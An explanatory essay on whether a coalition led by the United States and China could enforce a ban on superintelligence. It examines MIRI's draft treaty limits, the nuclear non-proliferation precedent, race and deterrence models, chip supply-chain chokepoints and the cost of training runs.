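# Can a coalition of major states stop outsiders from building superintelligence?

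## The question and the proposals behind it

The proposed international ban on superintelligence would prohibit building artificial intelligence (AI) that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. No public evidence shows that such a system exists, but some of the largest AI companies say they intend to build one. The ban's supporters, including well-known AI scientists and some legislators, want governments to stop the work before it succeeds. A common objection is that some country will refuse to sign and will build the system anyway. The states that join such an agreement form a coalition, and the outsiders are the states that stay out and any companies under their protection. The dispute is over whether a coalition of powerful states could stop every outsider, or at least delay them all long enough to matter.

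A ban on superintelligence would also have to cover other AI development, because nobody knows which step would produce superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft treats any unauthorised training run above a set size as an attempt to build such a system. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 sets a lower threshold for superintelligence. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), a summary of the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so.

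### Why one builder is enough

The case for a ban starts from the claim that AI systems are hard to control. Automated training, not line-by-line programming, determines how a system behaves. It sets billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from them what the finished system will pursue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers are therefore not on course to make a superintelligence safe before they build one. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards catastrophe as the most likely outcome of building such a system with present methods. Other experts are less sure. According to the paper, many put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences,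 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

If the claim is right, it does not matter who builds the system or where. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because everyone's safety depends on the least restrained actor. If several landowners each build a stretch of a sea wall, for example, the water comes in over the lowest stretch no matter how high the others are.

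Global warming depends on the total carbon emissions of all countries. If countries responsible for 70 percent of emissions halve theirs, and the rest do not emit more in response, the total falls by 35 percent and everyone gets some benefit. With superintelligence, safety depends instead on whichever country restrains itself least. If nine countries hold back completely but a tenth builds the system, the nine gain nothing from their restraint.

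The formula is too stark in one respect. A country without the chips, money or researchers to build a superintelligence doesn't need to be restrained, and a country that tries to build one may fail. Suppose five outsiders each have an independent 10 percent chance of succeeding within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Recruiting four of the five reduces the risk to 10 percent, but this is far less reassuring than a 75 percent cut in emissions would be, because the remaining 10 percent is a chance of losing everything.

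### The cautious stop, the reckless continue

States that fear superintelligence would be the first to sign an agreement to halt its development, while those that doubt the danger or think the benefits justify the risk would stay out. The halt would then bind the developers who would have been most careful, and the others would take the lead. MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which drafted the best-known halt agreement, concedes in its discussion of non-members that under partial adoption reckless actors race ahead, the odds of catastrophe or war rise, and the coalition has to resort to increasingly invasive countermeasures.

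A government that expects to be overtaken has a reason not to sign an agreement, even if it fully accepts the danger. It may argue that if somebody will build superintelligence anyway, it should be somebody careful. Companies already make this argument. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, has indicated that he is in the race because it would go on without him.

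The strength of the objection depends on how much a builder's care reduces the risk of catastrophe. In an invented example, a careful state that built superintelligence first would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless state would have a 30 percent chance. If the careful state halts and the careless one builds unhindered, the risk triples. If the coalition stops the careless state with probability q, the risk after a halt is (1 − q) × 30 percent, which is below 10 percent only when q is greater than two thirds. A coalition that succeeded half the time would leave a 15 percent risk, higher than if the careful state had won the race.

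If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that present methods end in disaster whoever uses them, both figures are close to 100 percent. Nearly any chance of stopping the outsider then makes the halt worthwhile for safety, and a halting state gives up the wealth and military power that AI short of superintelligence would have brought it. So two people can agree about how well a coalition would work and still disagree about whether to form one.

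MIRI's team replies that a coalition could stop outsiders from continuing if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The team thinks such a coalition could deter most projects, detect the rest and disrupt them if necessary. The team has tried to set out this approach in a draft agreement.

### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's team published the draft in November 2025. In it, the United States and China lead the coalition, because they lead in AI and because few other states could safely ignore the two of them together. They are the first and possibly only members of an Executive Council that decides unanimously. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, monitors training runs and updates the technical limits. The treaty draft on If Anyone Builds It instead has a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of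 the UN Security Council and ten elected states, which decides most matters by majority. MIRI's team preferred a council of two partly because the coalition can respond faster when fewer parties have to agree to a change.

The central limit is on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The agreement prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the articles explains that for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, open its code and data to inspectors, and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The Technical Body can then pause the run if it sees something alarming. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Further training of an existing model has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

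These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit, and by 2025 developers had trained around 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the agreement, people could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues admit that no one knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, and they set the ceiling low because no one could correct the mistake of setting it too high.

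A limit on training is hard to enforce if inspectors cannot find the computers, so members must move every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025) into registered facilities under monitoring. A university group could still keep a cluster of 16 H100s in its own building. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, so sixteen of them running continuously at that rate would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴ and break the main prohibition. The coalition also monitors the chip factories, so that new chips enter the register as they leave the production line.

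The draft also restricts research, because algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If research were unrestricted, a training run just under the ceiling would produce a more capable model every year. The restrictions cover more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and techniques for spreading a training run over many scattered sites, which would make it harder to find. They explicitly exempt narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. Scientists would probably resist these restrictions more than any other part, since the draft forbids publishing and teaching certain ideas as well as acting on them.

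If a member breaks the rules, the Council can order extra monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. A member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and help dismantle its capacity to build superintelligence before it goes. Outsiders get no access to the coalition's chips or to the machines that make them, and if they move towards superintelligence they face trade restrictions, visa bans and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action. Article I only obliges members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by those who enforce the prohibition on outsiders, so a small member need not take part in enforcement.

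The draft says a halt "must extend to all countries", and its authors expect that an American and Chinese halt without global enforcement would last only until the next-closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. They also believe that a coalition led by those two countries, if it were worried enough, could bring in the other potential developers or suppress their work sufficiently. These claims are in some tension, though both can be true. The whole plan depends on the coalition being able to do this, but the paper supports that claim with only a few sentences on the two countries' influence and the usual tools of pressure.

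### Other ways to begin

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed limiting training by treaty, with an international agency to enforce the limit. Newer proposals differ mostly in who acts first.

*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, sets out the position of the campaign group ControlAI. It argues against a purely American ban on new data centres, because companies would put the money into better algorithms, use the data centres they already have, or move abroad, and China would have no reason to stop. Leahy and Alfour think that any country should ban superintelligence itself at once, alone if necessary, since an uncontrollable system first threatens the government of the country that builds it. They would treat its precursors (chips, data centres, today's models) differently, because these bring economic and military strength, and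 a country that gave them up alone would be trusting its rivals to follow. They want limits on the precursors to take effect only once a critical mass of states has joined, a condition that treaty lawyers call a minimum participation clause.

Once the limits are in force, ControlAI would have member states impose them on every other country. Leahy and Alfour propose three measures: export controls against states that build data centres above a certain size, sanctions or embargoes against those that automate too much of their economy or put general-purpose AI into military command, and recognition of a right of self-defence against any state that pursues superintelligence. MIRI's team leaves out the penalties for economic and military use, but would also penalise a state merely for staying outside the coalition, by banning imports of its AI services and denying it chips and chip-making equipment.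 In Canada, ControlAI has asked the government to negotiate such a regime, and its campaign statement has the support of politicians from several parties and of the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, proposes in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, that Britain ban superintelligence on its own soil and then gather a coalition of states for a global ban. On the forum LessWrong, eva b proposes that middle powers form the first coalition and put pressure on the superpowers.

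### The nuclear precedent

Nearly everyone in this debate appeals to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and MIRI modelled the first article of its proposal on the NPT's. The NPT came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Five of them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, may keep nuclear weapons. The others promise not to acquire any, accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and keep the right to civilian nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and all three built weapons. North Korea signed, left and built them too. The notes to the draft on If Anyone Builds It repeat the general view that more states would have nuclear weapons without the treaty.

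The NPT is an imperfect comparison because it was meant to keep the number of nuclear powers small. Four more in half a century is a tolerable record by that standard, but a ban on superintelligence would fail if anyone built it. The NPT also let the strongest states keep their nuclear weapons while denying them to the rest, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require the two leaders in AI to stop first.

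### Where governments stand

As of late November 2026, no treaty of this kind exists, and neither of the two states that would have to lead one has proposed it. MIRI's drafters wrote in 2025 that the political will was missing, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) kept that sentence when it appeared in conference proceedings in July.

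At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The American name for the dialogue, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is confusing because the White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, expected the two countries to create a procedure for notifying each other of accidents, but not to agree on comprehensive rules. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

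The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, though VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. In his speech to the summit, Trump ruled out any broader agreement. He told the other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", and called AI "almost completely good" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

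Xi speaks more warmly of cooperation. He asked for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But the cooperation he has promoted this year consists largely of open-source models and help for developing countries. These would spread AI capability to more states, giving a coalition more potential builders to watch. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington issued new rules against remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

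Some legislators support an outright ban. The Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit superintelligence in the United States, with prison terms of up to 20 years, and would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent its development elsewhere. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A bill in Britain has the same aim, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

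On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to agree by next year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The UN's record on a narrower question suggests that agreement may be slow. On 21 November, talks in Geneva on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control ended with an agreement to keep talking until 2028. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes a campaigner complaining that this was the fourteenth year of discussion.

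## What an outsider weighs before it tries to build

A government outside the coalition may have no interest in building superintelligence. It will try only if it expects to end up better off than by holding back, and a coalition can influence that judgement in several ways. The inequality below keeps them apart. It is an invented illustration, not a published model, and it treats the outsider as a single actor that calculates. The outsider tries if

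**s[(1 − r)V − rH] − K − dP > B**

The term in square brackets is the expected value of finishing. With probability 1 − r the outsider keeps control of the system and gains a prize worth V, and with probability r it loses control and suffers harm H. The probability that it finishes before somebody stops it is s. The attempt uses resources worth K whether or not the outsider finishes, and with probability d the outsider also suffers a punishment P. B is the value of not trying, including anything the coalition offers in return. The outsider acts on its own estimate of r, which may be far from the true risk.

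Suppose V and H are both 100, r is 0.1, s is 0.3, K is 5, d is 0.8, P is 10 and B is 3. The left side is 0.3 × 80 − 5 − 8 = 11, which is more than B, so the outsider tries to build. The table shows what happens when the coalition changes only one term.

| Tool | Change | Left side | B | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial (lower odds) | s falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | −5 | 3 | Holds back |
| Denial (higher cost) | K rises from 5 to 15 | 1 | 3 | Holds back |
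| Punishment | P doubles from 10 to 20 | 3 | 3 | Indifferent |
| Inducement | B rises from 3 to 12 | 11 | 12 | Holds back |
| Persuasion | r rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | −13 | 3 | Holds back |

Deterrence by denial means making an attempt unlikely to succeed or too costly to complete, for example by withholding chips. Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm in response to an attempt. The changes in the table are not equally difficult, so the table can't be used to rank the tools. The break-even points are more useful. This outsider holds back if s falls below 20 percent or r rises above about 23 percent.

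The comparison changes when the outsider thinks the prize is very large. If V and H are ten times larger, the left side rises from 11 to 227. The punishment needed to deter the outsider would then be 290, or 29 times the original, because P does not grow with the prize. The chance of success, s, multiplies the prize, so cutting it from 0.3 to 0.1 now lowers the left side by 160 instead of 16, but the coalition would still have to push s below 2 percent to deter the outsider. Changing the outsider's beliefs has the largest effect. At r = 0.5, the bracket is zero if V and H are equal, however large they are, and the outsider has no reason to try.

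Punishment may also come too late. An outsider that succeeds and keeps control of its superintelligence may be too powerful to punish, and if it loses control, there may be nobody left to punish it. If the coalition can punish only failed attempts, d cannot exceed 1 − s, which is 0.7 in the example. Denial helps even when it doesn't deter an outsider, because at s = 0.1 nine attempts in ten fail.

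### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) examines when two self-interested states would both stop. One state is ahead of the other, and each chooses once, either to race or to pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control and ruins both states. If the winner paused, there is no such risk. The 15 percent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for extinction is often around 5 percent but who give higher odds for a broader class of disasters.

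Four other quantities enter the model:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, is relative to a safe win, which is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty blurs the link between being ahead and winning.

A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W. Pausing slows a state down, so a state is more likely to win if it races while its rival pauses. Depending on the numbers, the two states end up in one of four situations. In "Safe Harmony" both pause because catastrophe would be too damaging. In "Trust" both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will race. In "Preemption" both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races.

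Subversion is the most worrying of these for a coalition, because its members would be leaders that had paused. In one case under the paper's formulas, two hostile states (W = 1) face little uncertainty, and the gap between them gives the leader an 88 percent chance of winning if both behave alike. The laggard's chance of winning is 12 percent if both pause, but 38 percent if it races while the leader pauses. It will race unless it thinks a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader prefers to keep pausing, even against a racing laggard, once this ratio, C, is above about 1.4. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

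A laggard that is very far behind pauses only if C is at least about 4.2. This threshold falls to 2.6 if W is 0.7 instead of 1, and to 2.5 if technological uncertainty doubles. Inducements could therefore work by reducing what a state loses by coming second, as well as by paying it to stay out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players also take more risks when they are behind.

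After pausing, the leader in this model cannot withhold chips from the laggard, punish it or pay it to stop. If C is 2, the laggard has a 38 percent chance of winning and races. It would pause instead if withholding some chips cut that chance to below about 22 percent and left its prospects from pausing unchanged. The model therefore shows why a coalition can't rely on its own pause to stop others, but not that a coalition with other tools would fail.

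The two-player model makes the problem look easier than it is. Roussel and colleagues expect that with more states, a moratorium would be stable under fewer conditions. They also give both states the same C, so both fear the technology equally.

Another simplification makes the problem look harder. The model treats a "pause" as slow, safe development, so one state still wins when both pause. A laggard with a hostile rival therefore expects to lose everything even if both pause. If a ban held, nobody would win, and the laggard would have less reason to gamble.

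### The fear that somebody else will build it

The value of not trying depends on what the outsider thinks others will do. Much of this literature builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which any number of teams race. Each team has a level of capability and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is also its chance of avoiding disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

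If capability and corner-cutting count equally toward winning the race, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two fully hostile teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster and five run an 80 percent risk. Under the same assumptions, halving the hostility between two teams removes the risk. If two hostile teams can see each other's capability, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

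By this reasoning, a coalition that halts most of the competitors makes the last outsider safer, because in the model a team with nobody to race takes full precautions. I don't put much weight on this. The model assumes that full precautions work, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny, and an outsider that expects the coalition to shut it down still has to hurry.

The finding about information is awkward for a treaty, since governments learn from inspections and intelligence who is close to superintelligence. Later work suggests the opposite: *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

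Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They dispute the common description of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will.

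That is a low threshold for two states, but it rises quickly with the number of possible builders. If any one of ten others could leave the state with 0, all ten have to hold back. The chance of that reaches one in nine only if each holds back with a probability of about 80 percent.

Katzke and Futerman rate mutual restraint so highly because they think the prize and the danger grow together. A system that could defeat the armed forces of the great powers would be just as powerful if its makers lost control of it. Only very rapid progress would give one state such a lead, and that would leave little time to develop methods of control. Whoever ran the system could also use it to stage a coup at home. In the inequality, H and r would then rise with V. This is a good reply to the claim that a big enough prize will tempt every state, but it applies only to governments that recognize the link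 between the prize and the danger.

In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States builds superintelligence because it fears being overtaken. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds and a 20 percent chance that China will build if it doesn't, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. An outsider that reasoned this way would change its mind only if the coalition brought the chance of a rival building below 10 percent.

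*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) analyzes the extreme case of this fear, in which a state assumes that its rival will build regardless. The state then faces the catastrophe whether or not it builds too, so making the catastrophe worse does not deter it. The inequality can produce the same effect. An outsider that puts r at 0.4 normally holds back, because the left side is −7. But if it is certain that a rival will build an equally dangerous system if it does not, the harm is the same either way and drops out. The left side becomes 0.3 × 60 − 5 − 8 = 5, which is more than the 3 on the right, so the outsider tries. This happens even if it would lose nothing from a safe success by the rival.

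Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the think tank RAND, which covers the choice before a race starts and finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. If a coalition had really halted the leading states, and an outsider believed it, the outsider's situation would become less like the one Tan describes and more like the one in the RAND model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

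### Who stays outside

In these models, every state has the same view of the danger. Real governments disagree about it, and those that doubt it are the most likely to stay out of the coalition. The outsiders therefore tend to be the states with the lowest r, which are the hardest to deter.

The effect can be strong even if governments are right on average. Suppose the true risk is 40 percent, and ten capable governments each make an independent estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 70 percent. Suppose also that each government, like the outsider in the first example, tries to build if its estimate is below about 23 percent. Any one government has a 22 percent chance of making an estimate that low, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 92 percent.

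An outsider that doubts the danger is a threat only if it also believes in the prize and has the means to build. There may be few such governments, or none. A government that regards superintelligence as science fiction sees no danger in it but also no prize, so it has no reason to spend billions on an attempt. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to take this view for now. But the coalition cannot observe V or r, and a government that wants to build has good reason to hide both.

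### Whether some outsiders are beyond deterrence

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes a world in which either the United States or China is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Some other states and companies are hostile to a halt, and some of those want the wealth and power whatever the risk. The paper concludes that such actors "cannot be deterred" and that the coalition must make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods. It models the coalition on a wartime alliance formed to defeat an enemy, like the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union.

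Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because an outsider with no chance of success gains nothing from trying, however much it wants the prize. But the coalition had to push s below 20 percent in the first example, and that threshold falls to 2 percent when the stakes are ten times as large and to 0.2 percent when they are a hundred times as large. The coalition then has to be able to stop practically every attempt before it deters any, so deterring differs little from preventing. The MIRI author is therefore right about an outsider with a very high V and a low r.

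It is less clear how many rulers fit this description. A ruler who cares mostly about his own survival loses no more in an AI catastrophe than in a war that destroys him. If the coalition credibly threatens such a war, P is 100, the same as H, and the left side of the first example falls to −61. He would try to build only if he valued the prize at more than three times his own survival. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on such a threat when they say that even a leader who doubts the danger probably wouldn't want to test a coalition of great powers. The weak point is d, because a coalition would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed state, and the sanctions it might use instead have a mixed record.

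*The Coalition* weakens its claim slightly in a footnote, which allows that it may be enough for worried states to fear that undeterrable actors exist. This is more defensible. The coalition doesn't know whether it faces an average outsider, which punishment can deter, or an exceptional one, which it can't, and denial works on both.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a game to quantify the difference between deterring cheating and preventing it. Two countries have agreed to pause. Keeping to the agreement is worth 2.5 to each before the cost of monitoring. A country that secretly resumes gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if somebody does. A 32 percent chance of detection is then enough to make cheating unattractive. But if a country cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued the prize more than Gan assumes, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing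 that to 10 percent takes six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for. The payoffs are illustrative, but the difference between deterrence and prevention matters a great deal for a ban that would fail if even one attempt succeeded.

In Gan's game, the threat that the other country will resume its own development deters cheating. That threat is credible only if the strategic position a country would recover outweighs the added risk and cost of racing. A coalition that thinks superintelligence would be fatal would never judge that it does, so it can't credibly make the threat. It has to depend more on other means the more it fears the technology.

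### Would a state that understood the danger join?

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a state that understood the threat would want to sign the treaty and help enforce it, because its leaders don't want to die either. They concede that a reckless state might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. With those odds, the left side in the first example is 14, so such a state would try. But they think these odds are badly wrong. If r is close to 1, the left side is about −43, and it is negative even for an outsider that nobody threatens or obstructs.

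The reasoning is sound if r is that high and governments come to see it. But "understanding the threat" here means agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares, and many experts don't. A well-informed, rational outsider could adopt the common expert estimate of around 10 percent, and like the outsider in the first example, it would then try to build. An outsider might also accept that others would lose control but believe that its own engineers would not.

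The argument also depends on rulers having a future to protect. If a ruler expects to lose his power or his life anyway, H is close to zero, and his estimate of r must reach 47 percent, rather than 23 percent, before he holds back. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons in war. But North Korea gains security from having weapons it doesn't use, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence is itself fatal. The example shows that governments avoid what they recognise as suicide, but not that they would recognise building superintelligence as suicide.

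There is some evidence that opinion is moving. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year, and polls in which most respondents see AI as a risk to humanity. But the polls are American, and the estimates that matter most are those of governments that might stay outside the coalition. Trump's praise of AI in Shenzhen suggests that concern among the public and scientists does not necessarily reach the people who decide.

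A serious accident might change more minds than any argument. Tan doubts it, because the prize for coming first would remain. His conclusion depends on states still believing that a rival will build superintelligence regardless of what they do. If an accident persuaded the leading states to stop, and an outsider was convinced that they had, the outsider could avoid the catastrophe by not building, so a higher r would count against trying again.

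## How exclusion raises the cost of building

Changing a government's beliefs about superintelligence may take years, but a coalition can withhold the means of building it whatever the government believes. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. If those companies refuse to supply an outsider, its attempt uses more resources, which raises K in the earlier inequality. More importantly, the attempt takes longer, which lowers s, the chance of finishing before somebody stops it.

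### Who holds each link of the supply chain

Nvidia or another designer draws up the circuits for an AI chip, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, etches them onto silicon. The finest features require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC then mounts the finished silicon beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data quickly. Most of the chips go to a few very large American companies, several of which rent out time on them.

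The table shows who held each link in late 2025. Most of it comes from *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

| Link | Main holders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (United States) | Over 66% of AI computing capacity in use |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all leading AI chips |
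| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Most of the supply |
| Ownership of AI computing capacity | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (United States) | 71% |

Design is the easiest link to replace. Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips too, but all three depend on TSMC to make them. American controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC. It uses a separate Chinese manufacturing chain and accounted for about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025.

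Packaging, the step that joins the silicon to the memory, can also be a bottleneck. TSMC's packaging capacity was the main limit on chip production from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, by value, in 2025. Other buyers therefore have to compete for the rest, even if nobody excludes them.

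The finished chips are nearly as concentrated as the factories. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers large clusters, put the American share at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent.

### Why the cost rises in jumps

An outsider can replace a supplier that refuses to sell, as long as another one remains. The price it pays at each link in the supply chain depends on the cheapest supplier still outside the coalition. A country that joins the coalition raises that price only if that supplier is on its territory.

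Suppose, for example, that South Korea joins the coalition first, so that SK Hynix and Samsung stop selling high-bandwidth memory to outsiders. An outsider can still buy from Micron, an American company, and may pay somewhat more. If the United States joins next, the outsider has to turn to CXMT, a Chinese company that is only beginning to make this memory in volume. If China joins as well, the outsider has no significant maker left to buy from.

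An outsider needs every link in the chip supply chain, so a coalition has to close only one. The Netherlands alone could stop the sale of new EUV machines, but a hundred states with no part in the industry could join without raising an outsider's costs. A few states that produce nothing in the supply chain still matter because smugglers route chips through them or outsiders rent chips there.

Some restrictions also take effect faster than others. A cloud company can cut off a customer within days, but a ban on selling chips leaves the outsider with the chips it already has, and a ban on selling machines leaves its existing factories running. Outsiders can prepare for all three. Chinese firms bought roughly 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, before American controls took effect, according to a study of Huawei's prospects by Epoch AI (2026). Epoch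 AI expects the stockpile to last until some time in 2026. Negotiating a treaty could take years, which would give outsiders far more time to stock up.

### With China and without it

If the United States, its close allies and China all joined, MIRI's team thinks it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI chips. This is plausible for at least several years, because every supplier named so far would be inside the coalition. China's slow progress in replacing these suppliers shows how hard that is, even for a country with a large electronics industry.

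A coalition without China leaves outsiders with another supplier of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. About a third of those chips use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output would be around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028.

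China might keep all of these chips, since its own companies are short of them, but China could itself try to build superintelligence. It could also retaliate, because a coalition that excluded China would still depend on it for some inputs. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, China cut off rare earths and magnets in an earlier dispute, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Nvidia had to resume sales to China to restore the supply.

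However, China has more to lose from a general break in the chip trade. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to supply shocks as the United States.

### What a shortage does to a training run

Consider a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Nobody knows whether a run of that size could produce superintelligence, so it serves here only as an example of a very large project. Assume that each H100 delivers 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about half its peak speed, because chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data. The run then takes

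**5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 5 × 10¹⁴ = 10¹² chip-seconds**

or about 280 million chip-hours. At a rent of $2 an hour for each chip, it costs roughly $560 million. With 100,000 chips it takes about 116 days, and with 10,000 it takes over three years.

An outsider that can't rent chips has to buy them. An H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The table shows the cost of the chips, without buildings or electricity.

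| Chips obtained | Time for the run | Cost at $34,000 each | Cost at twice that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 116 days | $3.4 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 30,000 | 13 months | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | $340 million | $680 million |
| 1,000 | 32 years | $34 million | $68 million |

Doubling the price of chips adds $3.4 billion to the largest purchase, which a determined government could find, but doesn't slow the run. If the government can obtain only 10,000 chips, it spends 90% less but the run takes ten times as long, and more money can't shorten it unless someone sells the government more chips.

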